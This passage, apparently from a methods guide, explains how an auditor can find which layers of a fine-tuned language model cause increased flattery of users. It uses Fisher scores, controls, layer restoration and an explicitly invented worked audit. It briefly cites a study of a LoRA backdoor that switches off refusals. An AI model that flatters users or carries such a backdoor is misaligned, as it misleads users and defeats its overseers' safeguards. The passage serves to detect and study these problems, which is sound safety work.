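For each prompt, the auditor samples an answer from the base model and computes g, the gradient of the answer's log-probability. The total Fisher score is the average of ½(gᵀΔ)², where Δ is the change in weights from fine-tuning. To score one layer, the auditor uses only the entries of g and Δ for that layer's weights. The auditor then repeats the calculation at the fine-tuned model, with answers sampled from that model.

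The two totals estimate the KL divergence in its two directions, and the auditor should compare each with the exact value. This check is especially important for LoRA updates, where the best-known Fisher overlap score showed no clear relation to harm. It would also reveal reordered hidden units, because reordering would make the score far larger than the true divergence. If units have been reordered, the auditor can match each neuron to the most similar one in the base model before subtracting the weights.

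The layer rankings can differ even when the totals agree, because fine-tuning can shift Fisher values far more in some layers than in others, as Rostami and colleagues found. A layer that ranks high at only one of the two models is a weaker candidate than one that ranks high at both.

### Controls for the ranking

The simplest control is a random update of the same length in each layer. A real update that outscores random ones has moved in unusually sensitive directions. The auditor doesn't need to sample random updates, because in a layer with n weights their average score is

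½‖Δ_ℓ‖² × (sum of the layer's diagonal Fisher entries) / n

Almost any trained update will pass this test, since training follows gradients and most random directions barely affect the outputs. Minder and colleagues faced the same problem in choosing a baseline for removing a direction from a model's activations. They used differences between pairs of real activations instead of random vectors, so that the baseline would consist of directions the model uses. The equivalent for weights is an update from another fine-tuning run, rescaled to match the audited update's length in each layer.

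The best control is a harmless fine-tuning run with the same prompts, method and number of steps, but normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such controls, and one overturned an apparent success in the LoRA version of a backdoor that switches off refusals. Refusal words ranked near the top of the list for the backdoored model's weight update, but also for the control's. They were therefore evidence that training had affected refusals, but not that a backdoor had done so. An auditor without the original training data can only approximate this control, for example by using other prompts on the same subjects.

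The length of the update is the easiest control to compute. If ranking layers by ‖Δ_ℓ‖² gives nearly the same order as ranking them by Fisher score, the Fisher matrix has added little. An audit could follow *MixSD*, which reports the squared length of each update, its Fisher-weighted version and the ratio between them. The ratio measures how sensitive the outputs are in the direction of the update, regardless of its length.

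The auditor should then repeat the ranking with new prompts, new sampled answers and at least one other estimator, such as EK-FAC, since estimators can give very different results when a model is confident. Some differences come only from rounding. *MixSD* converts gradients to 32-bit numbers before squaring them because small squares can otherwise round to zero. If the ranking holds across these repetitions, it is reproducible, but it could still be wrong about flattery.

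### Restoring the top-ranked components

The decisive test is to restore the top-ranked components to their base weights and measure

share removed = (b_fine-tuned − b_restored) / (b_fine-tuned − b_base)

on the prompts kept for this purpose. The auditor should also do the reverse and copy the fine-tuned components into the base model, since the two results can differ when components interact. Each b should be an average over all the prompts before the division. Sun and colleagues divide separately for each prompt and then average, which allows a few prompts to dominate. If the two models differ by only 0.01 on some prompt and the edit changes b by 0.05, that prompt counts as 500%.

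As a control, the auditor should restore other components whose updates have the same total squared length. One such set isn't enough, because it might include or miss the real source by chance. With 19 randomly chosen sets, the top-ranked set has about a one-in-20 chance of beating them all if the ranking is worthless. The auditor should report the share removed for every set and the effect on the model's general abilities.

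Fisher scores and first-order estimates are most useful for choosing which neurons and directions to restore. An auditor hardly needs them for whole layers, because restoring each of 32 layers in turn and testing 400 prompts takes only 12,800 forward passes. If each layer had 11,000 neurons, testing every neuron individually on the same prompts would take about 140 million passes.

### An invented audit

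In a hypothetical audit, a 32-layer model flatters users more after fine-tuning, and the Fisher scores are highest in the last six layers.

| Step | Invented result | What the auditor may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the behaviour | b rises from −2.0 to 1.0 | The model flatters more on prompts like these |
| Compute F at both models | Scores of 0.35 and 0.44 nats; exact divergences of 0.40 and 0.41 | The quadratic approximation is adequate for the total change |
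| Score each layer | The last six layers have 0.21 of the 0.30 nats in layer scores, and 44% of the first-order change in b | The updates in these layers have the largest predicted effect on the outputs |
| Compare with controls | They have 36% of the squared length; random updates of that length score 0.002 nats; the same layers have 45% of the score in a harmless fine-tune | Neither size nor the usual pattern of fine-tuning fully explains the concentration |
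| Repeat | The same six layers come first with new prompts and with EK-FAC | The ranking is reproducible |
| Restore the six layers | b falls to −0.2, so 40% of the change disappears | These layers contribute to the flattery |
| Restore 19 equally large sets of other layers | They remove 37% on average, ranging from 14% to 54%; eight sets remove more than 40% | The six layers contribute no more than their size would suggest |

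The last six layers hold 70% of the Fisher score, and restoring them removes 40% of the flattery. But restoring equally large sets of other layers removes nearly as much on average, so it would be wrong to conclude that flattery is concentrated in the last six. An auditor who stopped at the second-to-last row might make this mistake, because every result up to there seems to confirm the ranking.

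In this example, the late layers had mainly changed the model's wording. The model opened its answers with more enthusiasm, whether it went on to praise or criticise. This accounted for many nats but had little effect on b. The harmless fine-tune didn't reveal the problem because its answers had a plainer style.

Because the control sets varied widely in how much flattery they removed, the auditor restores layers one at a time and finds that the sets that removed the most tended to include layers 11 to 14. These four layers account for only 12% of the squared length and 8% of the layer scores, but restoring them together removes 45% of the change in b. The first-order estimate for them was only 15%, because much of their effect depends on changes in later layers.

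The auditor picked these layers after seeing the results, not from their Fisher scores, so the 45% may be partly luck. On 200 new prompts, restoring the layers removes 43% of the change, compared with an average of 8% and a maximum of 15% for 19 other sets of the same size. Copying the four layers into the base model produces 30% of the change. The auditor can claim that the updates in layers 11 to 14 account for much more of the flattery than equally large updates elsewhere, at least on prompts of this kind.
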